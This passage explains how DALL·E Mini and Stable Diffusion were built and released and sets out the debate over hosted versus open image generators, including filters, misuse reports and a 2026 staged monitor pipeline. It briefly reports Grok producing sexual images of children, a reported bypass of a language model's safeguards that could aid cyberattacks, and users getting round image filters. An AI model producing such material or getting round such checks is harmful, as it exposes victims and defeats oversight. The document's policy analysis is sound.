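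Dayma therefore probably removed some sexual material from the training data, which reduced the number of sexual images users got without asking for them. In June 2022, the main obstacle to deliberately making an offensive picture was the poor quality of the model's images. The team could have added a prompt or output filter to the app at any time, because it controlled the servers that generated the pictures, but it couldn't impose one on people who downloaded the weights.

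### The model card and the licence

Hugging Face's ethics researchers helped write the model card, which gives Mega's training progress as of 9 June, while the app was rapidly becoming popular. Dayma's nine co-authors on the card included Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, and Irene Solaiman, whose later paper places release options on a scale.

The card describes the model as intended for research and personal use, including humour and plain curiosity about what the model would do. It also lists uses that people had already found, such as illustrating poems, making visual puns and placing characters in other fictional worlds. Against these it sets a list of misuses:

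- demeaning or dehumanising pictures of people, their cultures or their religions
- pictures that promote discrimination or harmful stereotypes
- impersonation of people without their consent
- sexual content shown to people who have not agreed to see it
- misinformation and disinformation
- extreme violence and gore
- sharing copyrighted material, or altered versions of it, in breach of its terms of use

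The item on sexual content protects the viewer. No item specifically covers a sexual picture of a real person made without that person's consent, although the ban on impersonation and a general rule against content "cruel to individuals" would cover many cases. The card encourages fan art but forbids some alterations of copyrighted work, and it leaves users to work out the boundary. The pictures that made the app famous, of real celebrities in ridiculous situations, were always close to what the card forbids under demeaning images and impersonation.

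The authors recommend automated filters to detect violence or pornography in the output. They also warn of stereotypes in the pictures and say that users should know about them. But the weights carried the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material for any purpose, so ignoring the list of misuses would not have broken the licence.

A copy of Stable Diffusion's model card on Hugging Face has the same section on misuse as DALL·E Mini's, with a note that it comes from that card and "applies in the same way". The section was written for a model that could barely draw a face, and two months later it accompanied one that could produce far more convincing pictures on a home computer.

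On 1 July 2022 Hugging Face also accepted an edit by Ezi that switched off automatic inference for Mega, so visitors could no longer run the model from a box on its download page. Ezi's similar proposal for the smaller model, titled *model card updates and hopefully it also deactivates the inference widget*, shows that the setting was meant to turn off this box. The edit to Mega's page came without an explanation, so the motive may have been safety, cost or that the box did not work. The edit did not withdraw the weights, and DALLE mini's repository still offered them under Apache 2.0 more than two years later.

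### Crude pictures as a safeguard

Dayma considered the pictures' poor quality "a big advantage". He told TIME that people could discover the technology through his app without any risk, because nobody would mistake its output for a photograph. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a frequent critic of claims made for AI, partly agreed. She argued that chatbots fool people easily because readers look for meaning in any text, whereas DALL·E Mini's glitches made the technology's limits obvious.

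Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a broader case for letting the public try such tools. He argued in Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a profile published by the investment firm Sequoia, that people who do not understand how AI is built are prone to misconceptions that carry their own risks. He had used DALL·E Mini to explain AI to his father, who owned a lawnmower shop and asked for a John Deere tractor on the moon. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in this view, since its business depends on people sharing and trying models.

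Ziv Epstein, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suggested in MPR News' *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* that making images with DALL·E Mini might in a way "inoculate" people against misinformation. Epstein qualified the claim with a "maybe" and cited no experiment. People who have seen hundreds of the app's smeared faces may instead conclude that fake pictures are easy to spot, which stops being true once image generators produce better faces.

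Mitchell worried that such tools would be used to depict people in compromising situations. Even a crude image can humiliate someone if others can recognise them. Dayma said the app went viral partly because it had become able to draw recognisable people.

James Betker, who built an open text-to-speech program called Tortoise, drew a different conclusion from similar worries. He told MPR News that possible misuse, such as faked recordings of politicians, had left him unmotivated to develop it further. A convincing imitation of a voice is a more immediate danger than a blurred picture of a celebrity, so the two men's choices are more alike than they look. Both also saw benefits in open tools. Tortoise gave voices to projects that could not afford actors, and small businesses had used DALL·E Mini for graphics they could not pay a designer to make.

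Dayma accepted that the protection was temporary. "You know, it's coming," he told Wired about realistic generators, in remarks that The Decoder quotes. He hoped his app would first teach people not to believe every image they saw. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, only nine weeks after the report of DALL·E Mini's new name.

Dayma also told Rao that deepfakes are more dangerous when only a few people can use a powerful model, because those few control what it makes. This argument does not depend on the images being poor. Wide access weakens that control and makes more people aware of what is possible, but it also lets more people abuse the model. Dayma's argument gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

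### Craiyon in 2026

The Algorithmic Bridge predicted in July 2022 that most users would leave Craiyon for DALL·E 2 once OpenAI opened it, but Craiyon is still in business. In October 2026 its home page, *Free AI Image Generator*, offered free pictures from text, along with tools for logos, tattoos, posters and interior design. Visitors could also enlarge pictures, remove backgrounds or search for existing images.

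Craiyon offers paid plans as well as its free service. *All Craiyon Plans & Pricing*, from the price tracker CostBench, listed three in September 2026, at $10, $20 and $70 a month. It listed unlimited images for all three, but private images only for the $20 and $70 plans. The generator on Craiyon's home page was set to "Public".

Craiyon's pictures have changed more than its business. The examples on its home page included a close-up portrait of a young girl, described as photorealistic, and a woman taking a selfie, as well as Yoda on a motorcycle and children riding Pikachus. Dayma's 2022 defence, that no one could mistake the app's output for a photograph, no longer fits a site that advertises realistic portraits.

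The company has also stopped sharing its current models. The Old Models Foundation, which runs an online archive of historical image generators that visitors can try, describes today's Craiyon models as proprietary. The foundation's 2026 timeline includes both DALL·E Mini and DALL·E Mega, running on the weights the team published. The Mega exhibit makes one picture per prompt and leaves out CLIP's ranking, so visitors will often get worse pictures than people saw in 2022. The timeline has no entry for OpenAI's first DALL·E, whose main network OpenAI never released.

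## How Stable Diffusion works and how it was released

Stable Diffusion came from the researchers behind the VQGAN that produces DALL·E Mini's pictures. Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer had first used compressed pictures to make autoregressive models practical. In December 2021, they and two colleagues did the same for diffusion models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). They called the method latent diffusion, after the latent, a compressed version of the picture. Eight months later, Stable Diffusion used this method to let people make pictures of 512 by 512 pixels on a home computer.

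### Compressing the picture

The best diffusion models of 2021 worked directly on pixels, which required a lot of computation. Training one could take 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, a graphics processor for data centres. Making 50,000 pictures took about five days on its faster successor, the A100. Rombach and colleagues argued that much of this computation went into detail too fine for people to notice, so they divided the work between two networks. An autoencoder learns to compress pictures and restore them, and a diffusion model learns to generate the compressed versions.

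The autoencoder resembles a VQGAN and trains with the same kinds of perceptual loss and discriminator. Stable Diffusion's version has no codebook, however, so it can keep the numbers for each patch without rounding them to the nearest entry. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from Ommer's research group in Munich, gives the dimensions. The encoder divides the width and height by eight and describes each resulting cell with four numbers:

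picture: 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values

latent: 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values

Stable Diffusion's latent has 48 times fewer values than the picture and, at two bytes per value, takes up 24 times fewer bytes. This compression is mild compared with that of DALL·E Mini, whose tokens take up 439 times fewer bytes than the raw picture.

Rombach and colleagues could use milder compression because their diffusion model uses a U-Net, which processes the whole grid at once. An autoregressive model needs steeply more computation as its sequence gets longer. The U-Net works through coarser and coarser versions of the grid to capture the layout, then returns to finer ones to fill in the detail.

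To find the best amount of compression, the researchers trained models that reduced each image's width and height by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. With little or no compression, training was slow. At 32, the autoencoder discarded so much that the pictures soon stopped improving. Factors from 4 to 16 worked best. After two million training steps, the model with a factor of 8, which Stable Diffusion also uses, scored 38 points better than the model without compression on the usual measure of resemblance to real photographs.

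Compression by a factor of 8 still loses some detail. A face 16 pixels wide and 16 high, for example, gets only 16 numbers. CompVis's model card lists the autoencoder's losses among the model's limitations, along with badly drawn faces and illegible writing. It also lists difficulty combining objects correctly, as in a prompt for a red cube on top of a blue sphere, a problem that has little to do with compression.

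### Learning to predict noise

To train the diffusion model, the program encodes a picture and mixes random noise into its latent. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in Ho and Salimans (2022), *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, is:

z = a × x + b × ε, where a² + b² = 1

Here x is the clean latent, ε is the noise and z is the mixture. The program chooses one of 1,000 noise levels at random for each training example. At the lowest levels, a is close to 1 and the latent hardly changes, while at the highest, a is close to 0 and almost nothing of the picture remains.

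The U-Net receives the mixture z, the noise level t and the caption c, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²

ε_θ(z, t, c) is the prediction of a network with weights θ. The double bars and the square mean that the program squares the error for each of the latent's numbers and adds the squares. It then averages this sum over many pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise.

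Suppose one number in a latent is 0.8, the noise for it is −0.5, a is 0.6 and b is 0.8. The mixture is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.08. If the network predicts noise of −0.3, it is off by 0.2, which adds 0.2 squared, or 0.04, to the loss. The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the clean number, (0.08 + 0.8 × 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.53. A perfect noise prediction would have given 0.8, so a network that learns to predict the noise also learns to predict the picture.

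The caption influences the U-Net through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers. At several layers, the U-Net scores each word's relevance to each position on the grid. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, which set how much of each word's information the position receives. Where a barn is taking shape, the network can draw mostly on "red" and "barn" rather than the words about the sky.

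Rombach and colleagues trained their own text encoder in 2021. Stable Diffusion instead uses the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP and leaves its weights unchanged. In its model card, CompVis credits this approach to Google's Imagen paper. Like DALL·E Mini, Stable Diffusion depends on a network that OpenAI published.

### From noise to a picture

To make a new picture, the program fills a 64 by 64 grid with random numbers, four per cell. The U-Net predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the U-Net makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner latent. CompVis used 50 of these steps in its tests. The decoder turns the latent into a full-size picture only after the last step.

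Stable Diffusion removes noise in small steps because a single large step would produce a blurred image. When the latent is almost pure noise, many different pictures could fit the prompt, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is an average of them. The early steps settle the layout, so fewer pictures are possible in later steps.

Guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives a formula that matches DALL·E Mini's super conditioning, with noise predictions in place of scores for image tokens. CompVis' sample code sets the guidance scale s to 7.5. If the U-Net predicts 0.2 for one number without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the scale as 1 + w, so their w = 6.5 is equivalent to s = 7.5. Like the DALL·E Mini team,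 CompVis left out some captions during training, including 10% of the captions in the last stage.

An older form of guidance used a separate classifier, which developers had to train on noisy pictures. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the newer form gives better results because a diffusion model has to account for the whole picture, while a classifier can label a picture correctly from a small part of it.

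In the 2021 paper, guidance improved the text-to-image model's score for resemblance to real photographs from 23.31 to 12.63, where lower is better. That was close to the 12.24 scored by GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model with about four times as many weights.

### Why it fits on a gaming computer

Stable Diffusion's U-Net has about 860 million weights and its text encoder has 123 million. Together they take up about 3.9 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, or half that at two bytes. Compressing the pictures reduces the memory needed for intermediate results, which grows with the size of the grid, but it does not make the weight files smaller.

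Some layers of the U-Net compare every position on the grid with every other. A latent has 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, which makes about 16.8 million pairs, and storing a two-byte number for each pair takes about 34 megabytes. A grid of 512 × 512 pixels would have about 69 billion pairs and need 137 gigabytes, many times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Pixel-based models avoided this in other ways, such as by making comparisons only on coarse grids or, as with Google's Imagen, by generating a small picture first and enlarging it.

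The smaller grid lets the weights and intermediate results fit into the 6.9 gigabytes that Stability AI reported for the public version. CompVis advised people with less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory to load the weights at two bytes each.

Latent diffusion is also faster. Rombach and colleagues compared latent and pixel models with the same number of weights at filling in missing parts of pictures. At 512 by 512 pixels, the latent models were about five times as fast, even though they reduced the pictures' width and height by only a factor of 4.

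### How LAION built its list of pictures

The training pictures came from a list compiled by LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started with Common Crawl, a public archive whose roughly monthly snapshots each cover about 3 billion web pages. Many pages include short descriptions of their pictures, known as alt-text, for screen readers and search engines. The team's software collected the addresses of pictures that had alt-text and sorted the texts by language.

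About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures. Each could process 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion addresses would have taken all 300 about four to six months. The team discarded texts shorter than five characters, picture files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and redundant or potentially malicious files.

CLIP did most of the filtering. It turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between them shows how well they match. A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The team removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This eliminated about 90% of the 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion in three groups:

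- 2.32 billion pairs with English text
- 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages
- 1.27 billion pairs with no clear language, often the names of products or places

An image-caption pair could pass this test even if the caption said little about the image. For example, one of the team's random English samples has the caption "BMW-M2-M-Performance-Dekor-Long-Beach-Blue-05". The filter also passed on whatever biases CLIP had, and outsiders could not properly examine those biases because CLIP's training data was unpublished.

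LAION published each picture's address and caption along with its dimensions, its CLIP score, and estimates of whether it had a watermark or sexual content. The detector marked 3% of the pictures as sexual, and the team left them in so that users could decide what to exclude. The team also used CLIP to try to remove illegal material, but investigators later found that some remained.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset in its current form only for academic research. LAION announced the dataset on 31 March 2022, and less than five months later a commercial service was running on a model trained on it. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had helped pay for the dataset and provided computing for it.

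### Training on the LAION pictures

CompVis published four versions of the first Stable Diffusion model, each a snapshot of the weights at a different point in training. Its model card describes the stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Picture size | Pictures from LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1, first part | 237,000 | 256 × 256 | The 2.32 billion English pairs |
| v1.1, second part | 194,000 | 512 × 512 | 170 million pictures of at least 1,024 × 1,024 |
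| v1.2, continuing v1.1 | 515,000 | 512 × 512 | English pairs with attractive pictures and probably no watermark |
| v1.3, continuing v1.2 | 195,000 | 512 × 512 | As for v1.2, with 10% of captions left out |
| v1.4, continuing v1.2 | 225,000 | 512 × 512 | A revised selection of attractive pictures, with 10% of captions left out |

A separate model estimated how attractive each picture was, and Stability AI wrote that early testers of Stable Diffusion had supplied ratings for this scoring model. Pictures selected for v1.2 needed a score above 5 and an estimated watermark probability below one half. The taste of a small group of testers therefore influenced which pictures were used for most of Stable Diffusion's training.

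Each step used 2,048 pictures, so the stages leading to v1.4 add up to about 2.4 billion training examples. The first stage covered at most 485 million pictures, about a fifth of the English list. Accounts of the end of training differ. Schuhmann and colleagues give 390,000 steps for the last stage, while Stability AI described v1.4 in its release post as v1.3 with a few extra steps. The model card is the most detailed of the three sources and probably the most reliable.

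The card lists 150,000 processor-hours on 256 A100s, or about 24 days of continuous use. Stability AI, however, announced that it had trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 A100s over the previous month. The whole cluster would have provided nearly 3 million processor-hours in that time, so by the card's figure Stable Diffusion used only about a twentieth of its capacity. CompVis estimated the emissions at 11,250 kilograms of carbon dioxide, less than the most credible estimate for DALL·E Mega.

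### Fine-tuning and add-ons

Anyone with the weights could build on this training without repeating it. Fine-tuning usually continues training with the original loss until the model can generate something it previously generated badly or not at all.

The LAION team had already tried fine-tuning GLIDE on LAION's pictures. OpenAI had published versions of GLIDE trained on data without people, so they could not draw people, and Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to restore that ability. They began with one gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which could handle only one picture at a time. To speed up training, they moved to eight A100s from Stability AI and used about 25 million image-text pairs.

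Changing every weight in Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes a lot of memory. For each weight, the common optimizer Adam needs the weight itself, its latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes per number, that comes to nearly 14 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results.

An add-on avoids most of this. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, low-rank adaptation, for language models, but it also works for image generators. Most of a network's weights sit in large tables called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

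new matrix = W + B × A

Stable Diffusion's text encoder represents each token with 768 numbers, so a typical matrix in it has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. In a rank-8 add-on, B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns. Each contains 6,144 weights, so the add-on has 12,288 trainable weights, about 2% as many as the original matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for the number of trainable weights as the rank times the combined number of the matrix's inputs and outputs.

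The product B × A has as many entries as W, but it can change W in only eight independent directions. This is often enough, because the base model can already draw faces, fabric and light, and an add-on for a particular person or painting style only has to adjust how it draws them. Adam needs running averages only for the add-on's weights, so training takes much less memory.

An add-on for 200 matrices of this size would have about 2.5 million weights and take up 5 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with a few gigabytes for the whole model. The base model stays intact, so a user can keep one copy and switch between many add-ons. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes add-ons as pluggable and reviews ways of combining several at once. A user can also merge an add-on into the base model, and generating a picture then takes no longer than it would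 without the add-on.

*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation*, a 2025 paper on producing add-ons automatically, points to a growing supply of ready-made ones on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. An add-on can teach a model a watercolour style or a neighbour's face. People who have downloaded a model's weights can use add-ons without anyone's approval, while users of a hosted model can do so only if the operator offers the feature, and the operator can refuse a request.

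### From Munich to the public release

Stable Diffusion came mainly from three organisations. CompVis, Ommer's group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, had developed latent diffusion and employed Rombach. Runway, which makes creative software, employed Esser. Stability AI paid for the computing power, which it rented from Amazon.

Much of what is public about their cooperation comes from a lawsuit that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI in London, partly over pictures used in training. The judge had to determine who had released the first version. Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, found that CompVis had published code and weights for its latent diffusion model on 21 December 2021, a day after the paper, and an updated model in April 2022. The method was therefore public before Stability AI gave Rombach and a colleague access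 to its processors. Rombach and colleagues had warned in the paper that cheaper image generation would make manipulated pictures easier to produce, and that deepfakes particularly affected women.

Messages in the court record show that the partners were still settling the licence and the model's name shortly before the launch. On 26 July 2022 Mostaque wrote that Esser and Rombach wanted to use the Apache licence, as DALL·E Mini had. The final licence instead prohibited certain uses. On 8 August Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, questioned whether the open model should share a name with Stability AI's own service. Passos warned that the public might blame the filtered service if someone made horrible pictures with the unfiltered model. The partners kept the name for both.

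Stability AI announced access for researchers on 10 August. By then more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day on its servers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that the planned public release was already controversial because the model could make fake pictures of public figures.

The weights reportedly leaked before that release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* describes users of the forum 4chan making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with a leaked copy, and dates the incident to 17 August. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch article, so the exact date is uncertain. If the date is right, research-only access lasted a week and the public got the model five days early. Stability AI had already promised a public release, so the leak had little effect on who eventually got the weights,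 but it cut short the period in which the partners could have learned from the researchers' use and changed their plans.

On 22 August CompVis put the four versions on its Hugging Face page and the code on its GitHub page. The download came with a model card and an adjustable output filter. Stability AI announced the release, linked to both pages and opened DreamStudio, a website where people could use v1.4 without downloading it. CompVis allowed commercial use but called the weights "research artifacts" and advised against building products on them without further safety measures.

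Getty argued that Stability AI was responsible for the downloads as well as for DreamStudio. Smith disagreed because the pages belonged to CompVis, the licence named Rombach and Esser as copyright owners, and Stability AI's links only showed people where to find the files. Stability AI was therefore not directly liable for the downloads of v1.1 to v1.4, although it had paid for the training and promoted the launch. The ruling is narrow because Getty had expressly given up any claim that Stability AI and CompVis were jointly liable.

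The weights, the code and the list of training pictures were now public, but the pictures themselves were not. The partners had to download them from the addresses in LAION's list and store copies on Amazon's servers to train the model. Anyone repeating the download later would get a somewhat different collection, since pictures on the web change or disappear.

By mid-October, according to press reports cited by Smith, people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times. DreamStudio had over 1.5 million users, who had made 170 million images. More people seem to have used the hosted service at first, although the download count excludes copies that people passed on and does not measure how many images people made with each copy.

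Stability AI published version 2.0 itself on 24 November 2022, after hiring Rombach. It had trained this model from scratch, with a different text encoder and a stricter filter for sexual pictures in the training data. Later releases were less open. In the model cards for the SD XL series of 2023, the company no longer explained how it had trained the models, and it offered version 1.6, from November 2023, only as a hosted service.

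## The case for withholding image generators or hosting them

Three months before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, Google had a strong image generator, Imagen, which it did not let the public use. OpenAI let the public use DALL·E 2 but did not release the weights. Neither company thought its model safe enough to release openly. Google's researchers wanted to deal with the problems they knew of before anyone outside the company used Imagen, while OpenAI's leaders thought some problems would be discovered only when people used DALL·E 2.

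### Why Google withheld Imagen and Parti

Saharia and colleagues released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. The first reason they gave was that people could use such a model to harass others or spread misinformation. On *Imagen*, Google Research's web page about the project, the team promised to explore a framework for release "that balances the value of external auditing with the risks of unrestricted open-access". Such a framework might have let outsiders examine the model without giving everyone a copy, but the team did not explain how it would work.

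The training data also worried the team. Google trained Imagen on about 860 million captioned pictures. About 460 million came from its internal collections, most of which it had filtered for pornography and toxic language. The other 400 million came from LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had audited LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues cited this audit when they concluded that Imagen was not suitable for public use. They also warned other developers against building user-facing tools on such models without paying close attention to the data.

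Birhane's team could do the audit because LAION had published its list. Nobody outside Google could have examined the company's internal pictures in the same way, so some of Google's best evidence for withholding its model came from data another group had published. Saharia and colleagues wrote that the finding showed the value of rigorous audits. That is a good argument for publishing training data, but a developer can do so and still keep the weights private.

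Google's own tests gave further grounds for caution. Raters compared an Imagen picture with a real photograph and chose the more realistic one, so images indistinguishable from photographs would have been chosen half the time. They chose Imagen's picture in 39.5% of comparisons overall and 43.9% when the researchers left out captions about people. Imagen also tended to produce people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes in pictures of people at work. Google Research warned of similar faults in Parti, such as stereotyped pictures of flight attendants and pictures of weddings that followed Western customs.

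Bias affects even users who mean no harm. A filter for forbidden requests would not help a student who asks for a picture of a lawyer, because that request breaks no rule. Google Research therefore wanted safeguards such as prompt filters, output filters and recalibration of the model before it would release Parti. Recalibration could change the model itself, but the filters work reliably only when the developer runs the model on its own machines, so Google's plans already suggested that it would host the model.

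### How OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 in stages

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes the company's approach as "phased deployment based on learning". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the Washington Post in September 2022, "You have to learn from contact with reality." The Post's article, which phpfastnews reposted as *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2024), also describes what the company did beforehand.

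In February 2022 OpenAI invited about 25 outside researchers to act as a red team and look for ways to make DALL·E 2 misbehave. They were most concerned about realistic pictures of people, which someone could use to harass, bully or exploit others. They recommended that OpenAI stop DALL·E 2 from generating realistic faces or accepting photographs of them. OpenAI kept the ability to generate faces but asked early users not to share the results. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that removing the feature would have prevented the company from learning how to offer it safely.

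The preview began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to the timeline that OpenAI published in September. In May, OpenAI announced that it would add up to 1,000 people a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list over a few weeks, so most of the 1.5 million users it had by September probably joined after that date. The slow stage was short, and OpenAI's lessons from it came from a much smaller, selected group.

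In May OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged less than 0.05% of the pictures users had downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. That comes to fewer than 1.5 confirmed violations per 10,000 pictures. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million pictures they had made by then, the total would have been below 450.

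These numbers show that detected misuse was rare and that reviewers could check the flagged pictures by hand. But they do not measure total misuse, because they leave out whatever the detectors missed and anything that users made but neither downloaded nor shared. The early users were also unusual, since OpenAI had chosen many of them and they could lose an account that other people were waiting for. On the other hand, some violations may have been harmless, because the rules forbade even political pictures.

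The number of confirmed violations would also have grown with the service, even at the same rate. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports over 4 million images a day by November. If users had downloaded or shared them all, the May rate would have meant up to about 600 confirmed violations a day.

### What an operator can do

Every prompt for DALL·E 2 went through OpenAI's servers, so the company could keep records and act on them. Its terms allowed staff and outside contractors to review prompts and uploads, which reduced users' privacy. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the service refused prompts that broke its rules and warned users that repeated attempts could lead to suspension. The service also limited preview users to 50 pictures a day. OpenAI set the limit to reduce the load on its servers, but a limit also slows down anyone who wants to produce abusive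 pictures in bulk.

An operator can change a hosted system for all users at once, without anyone having to install an update. In July 2022 OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI made the change at the system level, so the underlying model apparently remained as biased as before, but the change still helped with a problem that had led Google to withhold its own image generator.

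OpenAI had used early users' reports of biased pictures to develop and test this change. Law (2023) argued in *The coming AI 'culture war'* that commentary on image generators tends to overlook how users and researchers help refine a system after its release. The operator of a hosted model can use their reports to correct the model for everyone.

Operators have used these powers differently. Midjourney, also a hosted service, chose looser rules than OpenAI did, and Midjourney's chief executive compared them to a PG-13 film rating. The Chinese company Baidu used its control to block pictures of Tiananmen Square. X stopped its Grok model from making sexual images of children on its platform only after the model had produced some, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images*.

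### Representative Eshoo's letter

In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, the California congresswoman Anna Eshoo wrote to the national security adviser and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking the White House to act against the model. The full text of her letter is on Vote Smart, a voter-information site.

Eshoo reported that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and posted them in chat rooms. She added that threads on 4chan contained pornography made with the model, some of it depicting real people. She also quoted a message in which Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, told users to make sexual or offensive pictures on their own graphics cards once the model was released. Eshoo took this as directions for misuse. Mostaque may have meant only that Stability AI would not host such pictures,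 but he evidently expected people to make them.

Two of Eshoo's other claims are weaker. She wrote that Stability AI had taken no discernible steps against misuse, yet she mentioned the licence's terms on illegal content and the filter that came with the model. Her point that users could easily get round the filter was stronger. She also called it "plausible and probable" that people had made pornographic pictures of real minors, but cited no case.

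Eshoo's strongest argument for hosting was that nobody could know the extent of the misuse, because people could run Stable Diffusion on their own computers. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% had serious gaps, but nobody could produce even a figure like that for the downloaded copies.

Eshoo supported wider access to AI and praised Stability AI for sharing that aim. But she compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can produce either energy or "horrible atrocities", and urged the US government to investigate using export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology. Controls could have affected only later models, because people had already been copying the weights of the first version of Stable Diffusion for a month.

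Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, replied to Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana did not dispute her examples but thought she had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Khurana argued that people can also misuse Photoshop and the internet, and that the usual response is to hold the offender responsible, not to restrict the tool in advance. Khurana also noted that the US constitution protects many kinds of offensive speech and that Stability AI offered a filtered hosted version as well. Developers had built many new products on the technology within two months, and Khurana thought it could also help to detect illegal pictures.

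Holding offenders responsible works only if someone can find them. A hosted service can record which account made a picture, whereas a person who runs Stable Diffusion at home leaves no such record with the developer. The comparison with Photoshop also leaves out the skill and time it takes to fake a convincing photograph by hand, when a generator requires only a sentence. Khurana's reply is more persuasive about the breadth of Eshoo's proposal, since a ban on publishing the weights would have stopped harmless uses along with harmful ones.

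Nearly four years later, the US government used the power Eshoo had asked for, but on hosted language models. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce required a licence to distribute a frontier AI model. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), lawmakers wrote that this appeared to be "a significant new application" of export controls. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

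Anthropic responded by restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, inside and outside the United States. Duncan (2026) wrote that the controls had essentially forced the models offline. The government later eased its block on Mythos. Anthropic could comply because it still controlled access to the models, whereas Stability AI could have restricted access only to its DreamStudio website.

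### Outside scrutiny and competition

Outsiders could test DALL·E 2's output but could not inspect the model itself. The Post's reporter uploaded and edited well-known pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk without receiving a warning, although OpenAI's rules on public figures should have triggered one. An artist who worked with OpenAI also received no warning when generating a fake news photograph of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

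Such tests prove that the safeguards sometimes fail, but they cannot show how often this happens across millions of prompts or how much the training data contribute. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's 0.05% figure or the reported twelvefold improvement in diversity. A framework like the one Google proposed might have let selected auditors see the data and logs without OpenAI releasing the weights.

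A cautious operator may also lose users to less cautious rivals. Two weeks before OpenAI dropped its waiting list, Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) described Stable Diffusion as similarly capable, with "way fewer restrictions". Stable Diffusion was also essentially free, while OpenAI was beginning to charge. The Post's article, as reposted by phpfastnews, concluded that such rivals had weakened OpenAI's ability to lead by example.

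OpenAI loosened its rules on faces during the same months. In June it let users share realistic faces, and Murati said the company felt able to intervene if something went wrong. In September it let users upload and edit photographs containing faces, which it credited to improvements in its safety system. The release of Stable Diffusion may have hastened the September change, but it cannot explain the June one because the model was not yet public.

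Google later offered newer versions of Imagen through its own hosted services, too. OpenAI and Google both gave many more people access to their image generators without publishing the weights of DALL·E 2 or Imagen. Competition made withholding a model entirely harder than keeping control of one the public was already using.

### The checks on ChatGPT Images in 2026

OpenAI has added to its checks since DALL·E 2. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes an intermediate stage, which used automatic prompt classifiers and lists of blocked terms. ChatGPT also rewrote each prompt before the image model received it, for example to remove the names of public figures.

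The company's current image generator is ChatGPT Images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how a request passed through its checks in September 2026:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them.
2. A second model, the monitor, examines the prompt and any pictures the user has uploaded. It considers them together because an innocent photograph can be the raw material for a malicious edit.
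3. If the monitor finds no violation, the image model generates a picture.
4. The monitor examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

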